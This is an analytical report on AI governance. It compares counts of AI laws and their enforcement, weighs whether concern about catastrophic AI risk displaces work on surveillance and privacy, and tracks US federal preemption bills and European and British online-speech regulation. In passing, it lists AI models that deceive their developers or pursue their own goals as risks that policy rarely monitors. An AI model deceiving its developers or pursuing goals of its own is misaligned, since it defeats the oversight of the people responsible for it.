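| Council of Europe convention (for states that ratify) | Binding where the state uses AI; exempt for national security | Binding where companies use AI, but each state chooses the means | Binding only where officials use AI | Binding where platforms use AI, but each state chooses the means |

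## What counts of laws and their enforcement show

Six instruments are too few to show how governments generally treat surveillance, privacy and speech. Several research projects have counted larger collections of AI laws and policies, and they seem to disagree about privacy. One ranks privacy among the risks that AI documents cover most. Another concludes that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and do too little about harms such as surveillance.

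Most of the disagreement arises because the projects count different things. Suppose a city publishes an AI strategy that names facial recognition as a threat to privacy, which counts as a mention. If the council later forbids its police to run face searches without a warrant, that rule is a provision. The city applies the rule when it trains officers, audits their searches or disciplines someone for breaking it. Application therefore includes enforcement, but also milder activity such as training.

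### What AI documents mention

The broadest count of documents comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, working with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They rated laws, proposals and standards from AGORA, CSET's database of AI laws and policies, by how far each addresses 24 risks. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) piloted the method on more than 950 documents in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. In April 2026, CSET announced an update that took the number past 1,000 (*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

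The five risks that the most documents address are privacy, security flaws, governance failures, unreliable systems and lack of transparency. Concentration of power and environmental harm are among the five that the fewest documents address.

The researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the rest. Six documents is a small sample, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative has not finished validating the results. It has already found that the model tends to rate a risk as covered when a document merely uses the language of governance. This error would not change the ranking if it were equally common for every risk. But stock sentences about privacy are probably more common in policy documents than stock sentences about concentrated power, so the error may have raised privacy's rank.

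Most of the documents are American, and most of those are federal. Many are only proposals. A bill in Congress that never got a vote counts as one document, the same as the EU's AI Act. The map is therefore better evidence of what American officials and legislators write about than of what protects people.

AGORA also leaves out most laws that do not deal directly with AI. California's Delete Act applies to data brokers whether or not they use AI, so that rule would exclude it. Anyone using the map to find laws that protect people from data brokers could wrongly conclude that California has none. The error would be larger for the European Union, whose main privacy protection is its general data protection law, and smaller for American federal law, which has no equivalent.

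Leaving out general law also distorts comparisons between risks. It makes privacy look more neglected than it is, but barely changes how neglected AI-assisted bioweapons look, since general law hardly addressed them.

### From a mention to a rule

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined how extensively the map's U.S. federal documents cover each risk. They used 684 documents last active between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They relied on the same ratings by the same model, so their results add detail to the map but do not independently confirm it.

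A document scores 1 if it does not mention a risk and 2 if it covers the risk in a few sentences at most and gives no specific measures. It scores 3 if it sets out measures with clear procedures, which usually takes at least a paragraph. The table shows some of the results.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that set out measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
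| AI that leaks or infers private information | 184 | 48 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| AI that pursues its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

Only about a quarter of the documents that mention privacy say in any detail what someone should do about it. That is fairly typical, since the share is below half for every risk. Federal documents set out measures on privacy about as often as on weapons and cyberattacks, which is evidence against the idea that American AI policy is only about catastrophe. The comparison is less exact because an appendix prints the definitions of the weapons and fraud risks under each other's headings. If the headings are wrong, the figures for weapons are 160 and 62.

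The row on surveillance also covers disinformation campaigns and automated censorship, so the 50 documents could contain many rules on surveillance or very few. For example, a bill against foreign deepfakes and a bill to limit face searches by the FBI would both belong there.

The study also compared 14 sectors of the economy. National security appears in 415 documents, 282 of which cover it in detail, and the counts for public administration are almost as high. Finance appears in 93 documents, 36 of which cover it in detail. Hung and colleagues compared these counts with ratings from 272 experts, who had scored how vulnerable each sector is to each risk from 1 to 5.

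The researchers calculated the gap for each sector and risk by converting the expert rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracting the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. The experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, but only 20 per cent of the documents on fraud mention finance. With a rating of 5, which converts to 1, the gap would be 0.8. The researchers then combined the 24 gaps for each sector, giving extra weight to the largest ones, and finance scored worst.

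American banks are subject to a great deal of general law, which AGORA omits, so this finding does not show that they are unregulated. The formula also exaggerates the gaps. A sector with the highest rating would have no gap only if every document on the risk mentioned it, and not every AI bill needs to discuss banking. Hung and colleagues accept both points and treat the gaps as areas for further research.

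Conversely, a high count for a sector can overstate how well its laws protect people. One of the documents is an act that set up AI training for federal purchasing staff. It concerns government use of AI, but it would do little for a person whom an agency was watching. The large totals for national security and public administration are therefore weak evidence of how well Americans are protected from their own government.

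### Rules with enforcement attached

Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, used a scale that separates rules with enforcement from rules without it. The instruments are 21 prominent laws, declarations, voluntary frameworks and company policies, and Franklin scored each against 29 risks:

- 0 if the instrument does not address the risk
- 1 if it refers to the risk without requiring or recommending anything specific
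- 2 if it contains specific provisions
- 3 if it also provides for enforcement, such as audits, penalties or licensing

The average score across all 609 combinations was 0.64. Franklin also grouped the risks into eight categories, which gave 168 combinations. Only 2 per cent of those, or three or four, scored 3. Nearly all of these were in the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act.

The average is a poor guide to whether governments have dealt with these risks, because specialised laws lower it. If each of 29 laws dealt perfectly with a different risk and ignored the other 28, every risk would have an enforceable law, yet the average would be about 0.1, far below what Franklin found. The enforcement figure is also lower because the 21 instruments include voluntary company policies, and none of the voluntary instruments scored 3 on anything.

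Franklin's list of eleven risks that almost no instrument addresses is more useful. It includes monitoring for models that deceive their developers and plans for an international AI emergency, so people worried about severe risks can also point to gaps. None of the eight categories is specifically about privacy or surveillance.

One author did all the scoring, so no second reader could catch a harsh or generous judgement, but Franklin published the quotations and reasons behind the scores, which lets others check them. Even a score of 3 shows only that an instrument provides for penalties, and a regulator may never have imposed one.

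### From rules to action

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) also looks for evidence that governments have acted on their policies. Researchers in 135 countries collected public evidence on 17 policy subjects between November 2023 and September 2025, and a second team reviewed it. The average country score is about 35 out of 100.

The frameworks counted here can be laws, strategies or sets of guidelines. About 30 countries that had no framework on AI safety and security in the first edition, published in 2024, now have one. Nine of them are European countries that got one through the EU's AI Act, so there were closer to 20 separate decisions.

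Much of the worldwide growth is in non-binding documents. In developing countries, 78 per cent of the cases in which a framework addressed one of the 17 subjects were non-binding, compared with 42 per cent in developed countries. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that binding and non-binding documents should not be treated as equivalent, because an organisation faces no penalty for ignoring voluntary guidance, even though such guidance may describe a practice in more detail than a statute does.

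Fewer countries show evidence of applying a framework on AI-facilitated misinformation and violence than have one. Of the 135 countries, 49 (36 per cent) have a framework. The researchers found evidence of implementation in 59 per cent of those 49, which is 29 countries, or slightly more than one in five of the total. They found none in the other 20. The Index records some government activity on the subject in 47 countries in total, so 18 must have acted without adopting a framework first.

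It would be wrong to call the 29 countries enforcers. Adams and colleagues accept training courses, research centres and public awareness campaigns as implementation. The Gambia, which they single out for praise, backed its online protection policy with a national campaign to warn people about false information. That may be worthwhile, but nobody has to obey a campaign. Across all subjects, 70 countries had put a framework into practice through courses or workshops, while only 28 had independent oversight bodies. (Another passage of the Index gives 29.)

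The figure of 29 may also be too low, because the researchers could count only what governments had made public. They credited EU members with frameworks adopted in Brussels but looked for implementation only at national level. If the European Commission fined a platform for failing to deal with deepfakes, the fine would not count as implementation by the member states. The drop from 49 to 29 is therefore a rough measure of visible national activity. It is also slightly smaller than the average drop across all 17 subjects, where governments had acted on 55 per cent of their frameworks.

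Whether more action would be an improvement depends on the rule. The Index treats laws against AI misinformation as protection and commends Bangladesh's Cyber Security Ordinance, which makes some harmful online content a crime. But officials can use a law against false information to suppress lawful speech, and none of the Index's policy subjects would record that suppression. Someone who fears official censorship could reasonably be relieved that 20 governments have not changed their frameworks.

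### Governments' own use of AI

The Index found frameworks on AI transparency in 58 per cent of countries, but only 18 per cent, or 24 countries, require disclosure of the government's own AI systems. None of the 24 is in Africa or the Caribbean. Because a framework may be only guidance, the share of countries with a legally enforceable duty to disclose could be even lower.

Canada has one of the stronger disclosure rules. Federal departments must assess and publish information about the automated systems they use in decisions about individuals, and the government keeps a public register of its AI systems. The United States is also among the 24. But the Index assesses national policy, and a federal disclosure rule would not require a county sheriff to disclose anything.

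The researchers also looked for government uses of AI that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, the rule of law or democracy, using the EU's list of banned practices as a reference. They found credible evidence of such uses in 35 of the 135 countries. More than half involved mass biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition in public places. Others involved social scoring, misuse in criminal justice and AI in armed conflict.

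This is the most direct evidence in any of these datasets that existing surveillance remains a problem while safety policies multiply. However, the researchers recorded whether a government had deployed a system of the listed kind and did not assess what happened to the people it was used on, so a case may not be a documented harm.

The count of 35 is also probably too low, and the countries on the list are not necessarily the worst. A free press and active courts make misuse easier to find. The list includes Britain, Germany and the Netherlands but not Turkmenistan, one of the most closed dictatorships in the world. The Index's makers chose countries according to where they could find researchers, and Russia, Iran and North Korea are missing from it.

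The scoring makes this problem worse. A country loses 4 per cent of its score if researchers document one category of misuse, rising to a maximum of 10 per cent for four or more. They recorded at most one case in each category, so a local trial and a nationwide system would count the same. Dividing each country's final score by the average of its five component scores shows that China and the Netherlands both lost the full 10 per cent. Few people would conclude from this that Dutch residents live under as much surveillance as Chinese ones. Without any deductions, the Netherlands would have ranked first in the world instead of fifth. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the deduction may not capture how serious a government's misuse is.

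### Why the sources seem to disagree about privacy

Privacy ranks near the top of the MIT and CSET map because many documents mention it. Hung and colleagues counted only documents with specific measures, which excluded three-quarters of the federal ones. Adams and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion because they also looked at what governments do. The United States fits all three findings. It has dozens of federal AI documents with detailed measures on privacy, though many are only proposals, and it is on the list of 35.

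The projects also define the subject differently. The map's privacy category covers AI systems that leak personal data or infer private facts about people without their consent. Deliberate state surveillance of citizens falls in the category with disinformation and censorship. A legislature could therefore score well on privacy by passing excellent rules against chatbots that leak personal data, even if it did nothing about street cameras.

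Neither project gives much weight to ordinary data protection law. AGORA mostly excludes it. The Index has no separate policy subject for privacy, although its researchers accepted the EU's data protection law as evidence on other subjects. It does include a measure of data protection among its 15 background conditions, but that measure makes up only about 1.2 per cent of a country's score. A country with strong privacy law and no AI strategy would score lower in the Index than its residents' actual protection would justify.

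None of these projects counts fines, orders to delete data or compensation paid to victims. Two laws with the same wording would get the same marks on the map and in Franklin's matrix, even if one data protection authority had fined a company a billion euros and the other had not opened a case in years.

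## Whether attention to future AI risks displaces present harms

The displacement claim is that warnings about future AI risks draw attention, money or legislative time away from harms that are already happening. Concern about frontier AI cannot explain most of the weak protection against surveillance and misuse of data, because much of that weakness is older, but it could still be making the protection weaker.

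Testing the claim that warnings about AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms means asking what people would have done without those warnings. The answer may differ for voters, researchers and legislators. The best evidence is on public opinion, and it counts against the claim. The claim is most plausible in Congress, where one bill could add federal rules on catastrophic risk and cancel state rules on other subjects.

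### Public opinion

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Three groups each saw five headlines with opening lines, about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups.

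Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows the main effects of the existential headlines, compared with no headlines. The adjusted P value measures how easily chance could produce such a result, after correcting for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

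| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
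| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. Even after reading about extinction, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

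Only the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2 supports the displacement claim, and it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The drop disappeared in Study 3, which repeated the question with more people and had each of them rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. A calculation from the published figures indicates that Study 3 could have missed a drop of about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, but probably not one of 0.4.

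This experiment is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because participants read five headlines and answered questions in the same survey. They could also rate every risk highly, whereas a newspaper editor or committee chair has to leave some risks out.

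Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, had 1,063 Americans choose between messages about AI. The survey, run in October 2025, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, but still came fourth.

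The researchers work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, and they measured which messages people found compelling, not whether anyone then signed a petition. Their result still makes it hard to believe that concern about extinction has displaced all of the public's other concerns. But none of the six themes was surveillance, privacy or censorship, so the test cannot show how much people care about those.

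Trippenbach and colleagues want stronger policies against severe AI risks, and they advise campaigners to build support for such policies by talking about jobs and children. If campaigners follow this advice, the public will hear more about existing harms, but mostly about those that test well with audiences. Secret purchases of location data may be harder to campaign on than children's relationships with chatbots.

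This evidence does not establish what legislators do. Trippenbach and colleagues also drew on a June 2025 survey in which about 2,000 people in each of five countries ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. They argue that when the public ranks an issue low, institutions and elites mostly decide the outcome. Legislators could therefore neglect privacy even while voters remained worried about it.

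*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, accepting Hoes and Gilardi's result for individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

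### Research

Researchers who study severe AI risks and those who study existing harms mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured this separation using papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics from a total of 102,329. The safety keywords include loss of control and deception, and the ethics keywords include bias, privacy and facial recognition. They classified 2,874 of the selected papers as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed.

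Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same camp, compared with about half if they had chosen co-authors without regard to camp. However, 51 per cent of these authors had a mixed record. The published percentages are consistent with each other only if both people in every counted collaboration had been assigned to a camp, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left out the mixed authors or put each of them in one camp. Either choice makes the divide look cleaner than it is.

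They also conclude that the links between the camps are fragile. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85 per cent of the connections to 5 per cent of papers, although their results table gives the figure for authors. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-authorship chains between the camps. But when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5 per cent still accounted for 86.4 per cent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, and would exist without any divide between safety and ethics.

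The evidence on how closely safety and ethics researchers are connected is also mixed. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships links 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with an expected 21.5 per cent if the labels were random. But such chains link only 15 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

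Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers discuss instead of who wrote them. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, many of them from laboratories' and researchers' own websites. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. It placed 95.4 per cent of the papers in the study's "disengagement" category. Of the remaining 163, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to a separate agenda, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked the other field.

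A paper that tests a face-matching program for racial bias has no particular reason to discuss rogue AI, so most of the 95.4 per cent could be ordinary specialisation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, however, describe "disengagement" partly as a refusal to talk. They also found that the two fields share concerns about transparency, reproducible results and weak governance, so the separation may waste effort even if nobody intends it.

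Counts of co-authors and citations can show that two fields are separate, but not that one displaces the other. Heart surgeons and cancer researchers seldom write papers together, but this does not show that cancer research takes money from heart surgery. Showing displacement would require evidence that funding or staff had moved from existing harms to future risks, or that work on existing harms had grown more slowly than it otherwise would have.

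The split between researchers who study future risks and those who study present harms could still lead one concern to displace the other if governments took advice from only one group. Roytburg and Miller think this is already happening, but they overstate how far major international reports on AI safety neglect bias and fairness. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report, which they cite, has sections on both bias and privacy.

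Grants are a more direct test. Warnings about extinction reached a wide audience in the spring of 2023, so any sudden loss of money for work on existing harms should have shown up soon afterwards. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. The foundation also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. On 1 November, as the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

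These grants suggest that funding did not collapse, but they don't rule out a slower effect. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, and interest in AI was growing generally after the release of ChatGPT. Funding for work on existing harms might have grown faster without the warnings about future risks, or the warnings might have increased it by making AI seem more important.

### Legislators' attention

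American policymakers continued to address existing harms in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy technology. The Bletchley summit fits the displacement claim better, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. But an international summit has good reason to focus on dangers that cross borders, while governments can deal with biased hiring software at home.

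Introducing a bill takes a legislator very little effort, so these examples show interest more than results. Congress has never passed a general privacy law. It had been failing to pass one for many years before its hearings covered the risk of human extinction from AI, so AI safety cannot be the main reason for that failure. It could have become an additional reason since then, if committees with limited time chose a frontier AI bill over a privacy bill.

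Federal preemption could displace protections even if legislators had unlimited time. Suppose a state requires developers to test their models for racial bias before release. Congress then passes a law that bars states from regulating how companies develop AI, and sets federal rules only on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The state's testing requirement no longer applies, and no federal requirement replaces it. Legislators worried about catastrophe may have voted for the law to get the safety rules, while others voted for it to get rid of state laws.

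### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would require large frontier developers to publish safety plans, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. For three years, it would also override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would not override state laws on how people use or deploy models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

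A document from Trahan's office named some of the laws that would stop applying. They included California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information, and part of SB 942, a California law on marking AI-generated content. It also said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version.

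Critics thought the draft would do much more damage. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "trades away existing and future child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws". Some groups that worry about severe risks also opposed the trade. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophe and loss of control, but told Roll Call that states had already done far more for children and consumers than this proposal would.

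The wording supports only part of this criticism. A state limit on when police may use facial recognition should survive because it regulates use. California's Delete Act should also survive because it regulates data brokers and isn't specific to AI development. In the areas of surveillance, privacy and speech, the public would most clearly lose information about training data.

The line between development and use is less clear for chatbots. If a state forbade companion chatbots from encouraging self-harm, a developer might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that the state was regulating development. The draft would also stop states from writing new development rules for harms nobody has noticed yet. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, had this in mind when he complained that the bill turned a floor into "a federal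 ceiling".

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override in July. After seven weeks of comments, they turned the draft's main frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors.

States could no longer impose new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and verification of frontier models, and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists what states would keep:

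- laws that apply generally, such as consumer protection and privacy laws that are not specific to AI
- rules on how people and companies use or deploy AI
- laws that protect minors
- rules on the state's own purchases and use of AI, which would include police software

This largely answers Haworth's objection. California's training-data law would probably also survive, because it has little to do with catastrophic risk. The bill would mainly hurt people who want stronger frontier rules, since a state could no longer require audits that Congress had considered unnecessary. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI still called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he said it had flaws he would like to see fixed.

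The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would do almost nothing about existing harms. It defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, so the sheriff's search for protesters would fall outside that definition too. The bill omits such harms by design, but it would not displace existing protections against them, because the state laws that might restrain the sheriff would remain in force.

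Its strongest new power is an emergency order that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order, based on a preliminary finding, would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary would need new findings to renew it. Developers could demand a hearing and go to court, and Congress would receive every order.

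These limits would have helped Anthropic when Commerce issued its Fable 5 directive in June. The bill would also bar federal officials from restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk by any other means. But an official who gave a different reason, such as foreign military use, might still be able to use export controls.

### What the sponsors and the White House want

The sponsors' main defence is that developers need one set of rules. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations". This argument is reasonable for frontier safety plans, because a developer trains one model for the whole country and gains little from filing three versions of the same document. It is a weaker defence of the June draft, which would have overridden state rules on training data without replacing them with a federal rule.

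The patchwork is also smaller than claimed, since California and New York already require nearly the same plans. A federal law could set a minimum standard and let states go further, as Amodei wants in most areas. Developers would face some extra state rules, but nobody would lose protection.

Concern about catastrophe did not create the demand to preempt state AI laws. Republican lawmakers were already trying again to stop states from enforcing those laws in November 2025, months before the frontier drafts (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The White House's March 2026 framework asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" on AI. According to Biometric Update, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it was "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but would let them enforce general laws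 against fraud and laws protecting consumers and children.

Companies and their allies would want fewer state laws even if nobody worried about rogue models. But safety rules may help them pass a bill by giving Democrats and safety campaigners something in return for their support. The claim that attention to future risks displaces present harms is most convincing in this form. It depends on what safety supporters accept in the deal, and the opposition from Carson and Steinhauser shows that some of them would reject a bad deal. The July bill suggests that such opposition can work, although the public record does not show which comments persuaded the sponsors.

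### The Senate draft and the state of the bills

The Senate draft that Stan reported in September could bring the problem back because it combines its duty of care and blocking power with an override of state AI laws. A duty of care generally requires a company to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. Depending on which harms Congress included, the duty could help someone defamed by a chatbot as well as the victims of a cyberattack.

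The bill's effect on existing protections depends on how broadly the final text defines a state AI law. If the definition covered any law that mentions AI, Congress could cancel state rules on companion chatbots, deepfakes and automated hiring, and people harmed by these technologies would have to rely on the federal duty of care and older general laws. If senators copied the July bill's list of exceptions, most of those state rules would remain in force. Stronger federal safety powers in the bill may tempt its supporters to accept a broader override of state laws in exchange.

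Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees in July. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. Sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, and could widen or narrow the override.

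## Regulators' record on online speech

The federal bills would let officials stop the release of an AI model. How officials have used their existing power over online speech is one way to judge whether to trust them with this one. Some have caused platforms to remove or hide lawful posts, sometimes without issuing an order. Others have been slow to act against plainly illegal images.

### Germany's deletion deadlines

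Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) was an early test of punishing platforms for what they leave up. From January 2018, social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany had to delete "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other illegal posts within seven days. The law enforced existing speech crimes, such as incitement to hatred, and created no new ones. Companies that systematically broke the rules risked fines of up to €50 million, but there was no fine for deleting too much.

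Such a law can lead companies to remove lawful posts. Suppose a moderator thinks a post has a 1 per cent chance of being illegal, and leaving up an illegal post would cost the company €10,000 in expected penalties. Leaving this one up then costs €100 on average. If deleting a lawful post costs only €50, by annoying a user, the company will delete this one, even though 99 out of 100 such posts are lawful. If each wrongful deletion cost €2,000 instead, the company would keep any post that was less than about 17 per cent likely to be illegal.

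Those figures are invented, and they overstate the pressure under NetzDG, because a single wrong decision did not count as a systematic failure. Still, an embarrassing case came within days, when Twitter locked the account of the satirical magazine *Titanic* for parodying an anti-Muslim tweet by Beatrix von Storch, a far-right politician. But platforms left most reported items up. In the first half of 2018, Facebook removed 21 per cent of the items reported under the law, YouTube 27 per cent and Twitter 11 per cent, according to their own reports.

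Those reports don't show how many of the removed posts were lawful. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, studied this in *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024). Its researchers collected comments from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden, checked which ones later disappeared, and had legal experts judge whether those broke national law. The table gives the share of deleted comments that were lawful.

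| Country | Facebook | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Sweden | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| France | 92.1% | 87.5% |

The German figures are weak evidence that NetzDG caused mass over-removal, though people often cite them as proof. The researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. They also missed comments that a filter caught before they could collect them, and these may have included the most obviously illegal ones.

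The percentages are also easy to misread. For example, a page might receive 10,000 comments, 10 of them illegal, and delete those 10 along with 490 lawful comments that are spam or personal abuse. Lawful comments would then make up 98 per cent of the deletions, although the page had deleted only about 5 per cent of all lawful comments.

Sweden had no law like NetzDG, yet about 19 in 20 of its deleted comments were also lawful. The study is therefore good evidence that a great deal of lawful speech disappears from large platforms, but most of it probably disappears for reasons other than the threat of German fines.

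The best-known fines under NetzDG mainly concerned reporting and complaints procedures rather than particular posts. The Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for under-reporting complaints. In 2022 it fined Telegram about €5 million for having no proper complaints channel and no legal contact in Germany. Legislators gave users a way to contest deletions in 2021, more than three years after the law's deletion deadlines took effect. Germany repealed most of the law in May 2024, when European rules replaced it.

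### The Digital Services Act and the fine on X

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. It leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU and national laws. A platform that learns of an illegal post must act promptly or risk liability for it, so it still has a reason to delete posts when in doubt. But the platform must tell users why it removed their posts and let them appeal, and they can take the dispute to an outside body. Services with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess the risks they create, including risks to freedom of expression. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

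The Commission issued its first fine under the Act on 5 December 2025, when it ordered X, Elon Musk's social network, to pay €120 million for three failures of transparency:

- X sold blue check marks that suggested it had verified an account, without meaningfully checking who was behind it.
- Its archive of advertisements lacked information that researchers need to detect scams.
- It obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data.

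It is hard to call this fine censorship, because X could have fixed all three violations without deleting any posts. But the decision did not cover the more sensitive part of the Commission's investigation, which concerned illegal posts and the manipulation of users.

American critics worry more about what the Act could be used for. In July 2025, the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee published *The Foreign Censorship Threat*, which cited a Commission workshop exercise that treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. The majority also argued that because platforms prefer one set of rules worldwide, European demands end up restricting Americans.

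In August 2024, Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the Digital Services Act, published a letter to Elon Musk shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. Breton reminded Musk of X's duties to limit harmful content and mentioned the investigations already under way. The Commission said it had not approved the letter's timing or wording. The interview went ahead and no lawful speech was removed, but Breton had linked a political interview to his power to punish the company that carried it.

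The Commission argues that the Act does not decide which opinions people may post. Platforms log their moderation decisions in a public database and attribute nearly all of them to their own rules. This evidence is relevant but not conclusive, because a company can write its rules with the regulator in mind. The log would then record the company's choice but not the pressure that led to it.

In December 2025 the American government also barred Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country, including Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Arguing that platforms should remove more content is lawful speech, so it is strange to punish it in the name of free expression.

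By the summer, X had proposed measures to correct the violations, and the Commission accepted them, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still contesting the fine, and in September the US government announced that it would join the case on Musk's side, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reported.

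### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers far more companies than NetzDG did, from the largest platforms to hobby forums. Since 17 March 2025, services have had to take proportionate measures against illegal content, and since 25 July 2025 they have had to protect children from content that is lawful for adults. For pornography, they must use "highly effective" age checks. Ofcom can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

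The July deadline affected lawful speech within a week. BBC Verify found that X and Reddit were hiding posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine from users who had not proved their age. X had also restricted a clip of an MP's House of Commons speech about grooming gangs. Adults could still see these posts after an age check, but some don't want to give a company an image of their face or their identity documents to read the news.

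Ministers replied that the Act was not meant to restrict political debate and that it requires platforms to consider freedom of expression. That is true, but the Act's rules on keeping material from children cover graphic violence as well as pornography. A cautious company therefore had a reason to hide war footage, though much less reason to hide a parliamentary speech.

Some small sites closed. The Hamster Forum, where people discussed their pets, shut down when the illegal-content duties began because its owner did not want the legal burden. Ofcom had said that small, low-risk services would not have to do much. The volunteers who run such sites still had to read long guidance and complete a written risk assessment, and they faced a maximum fine meant for much larger companies.

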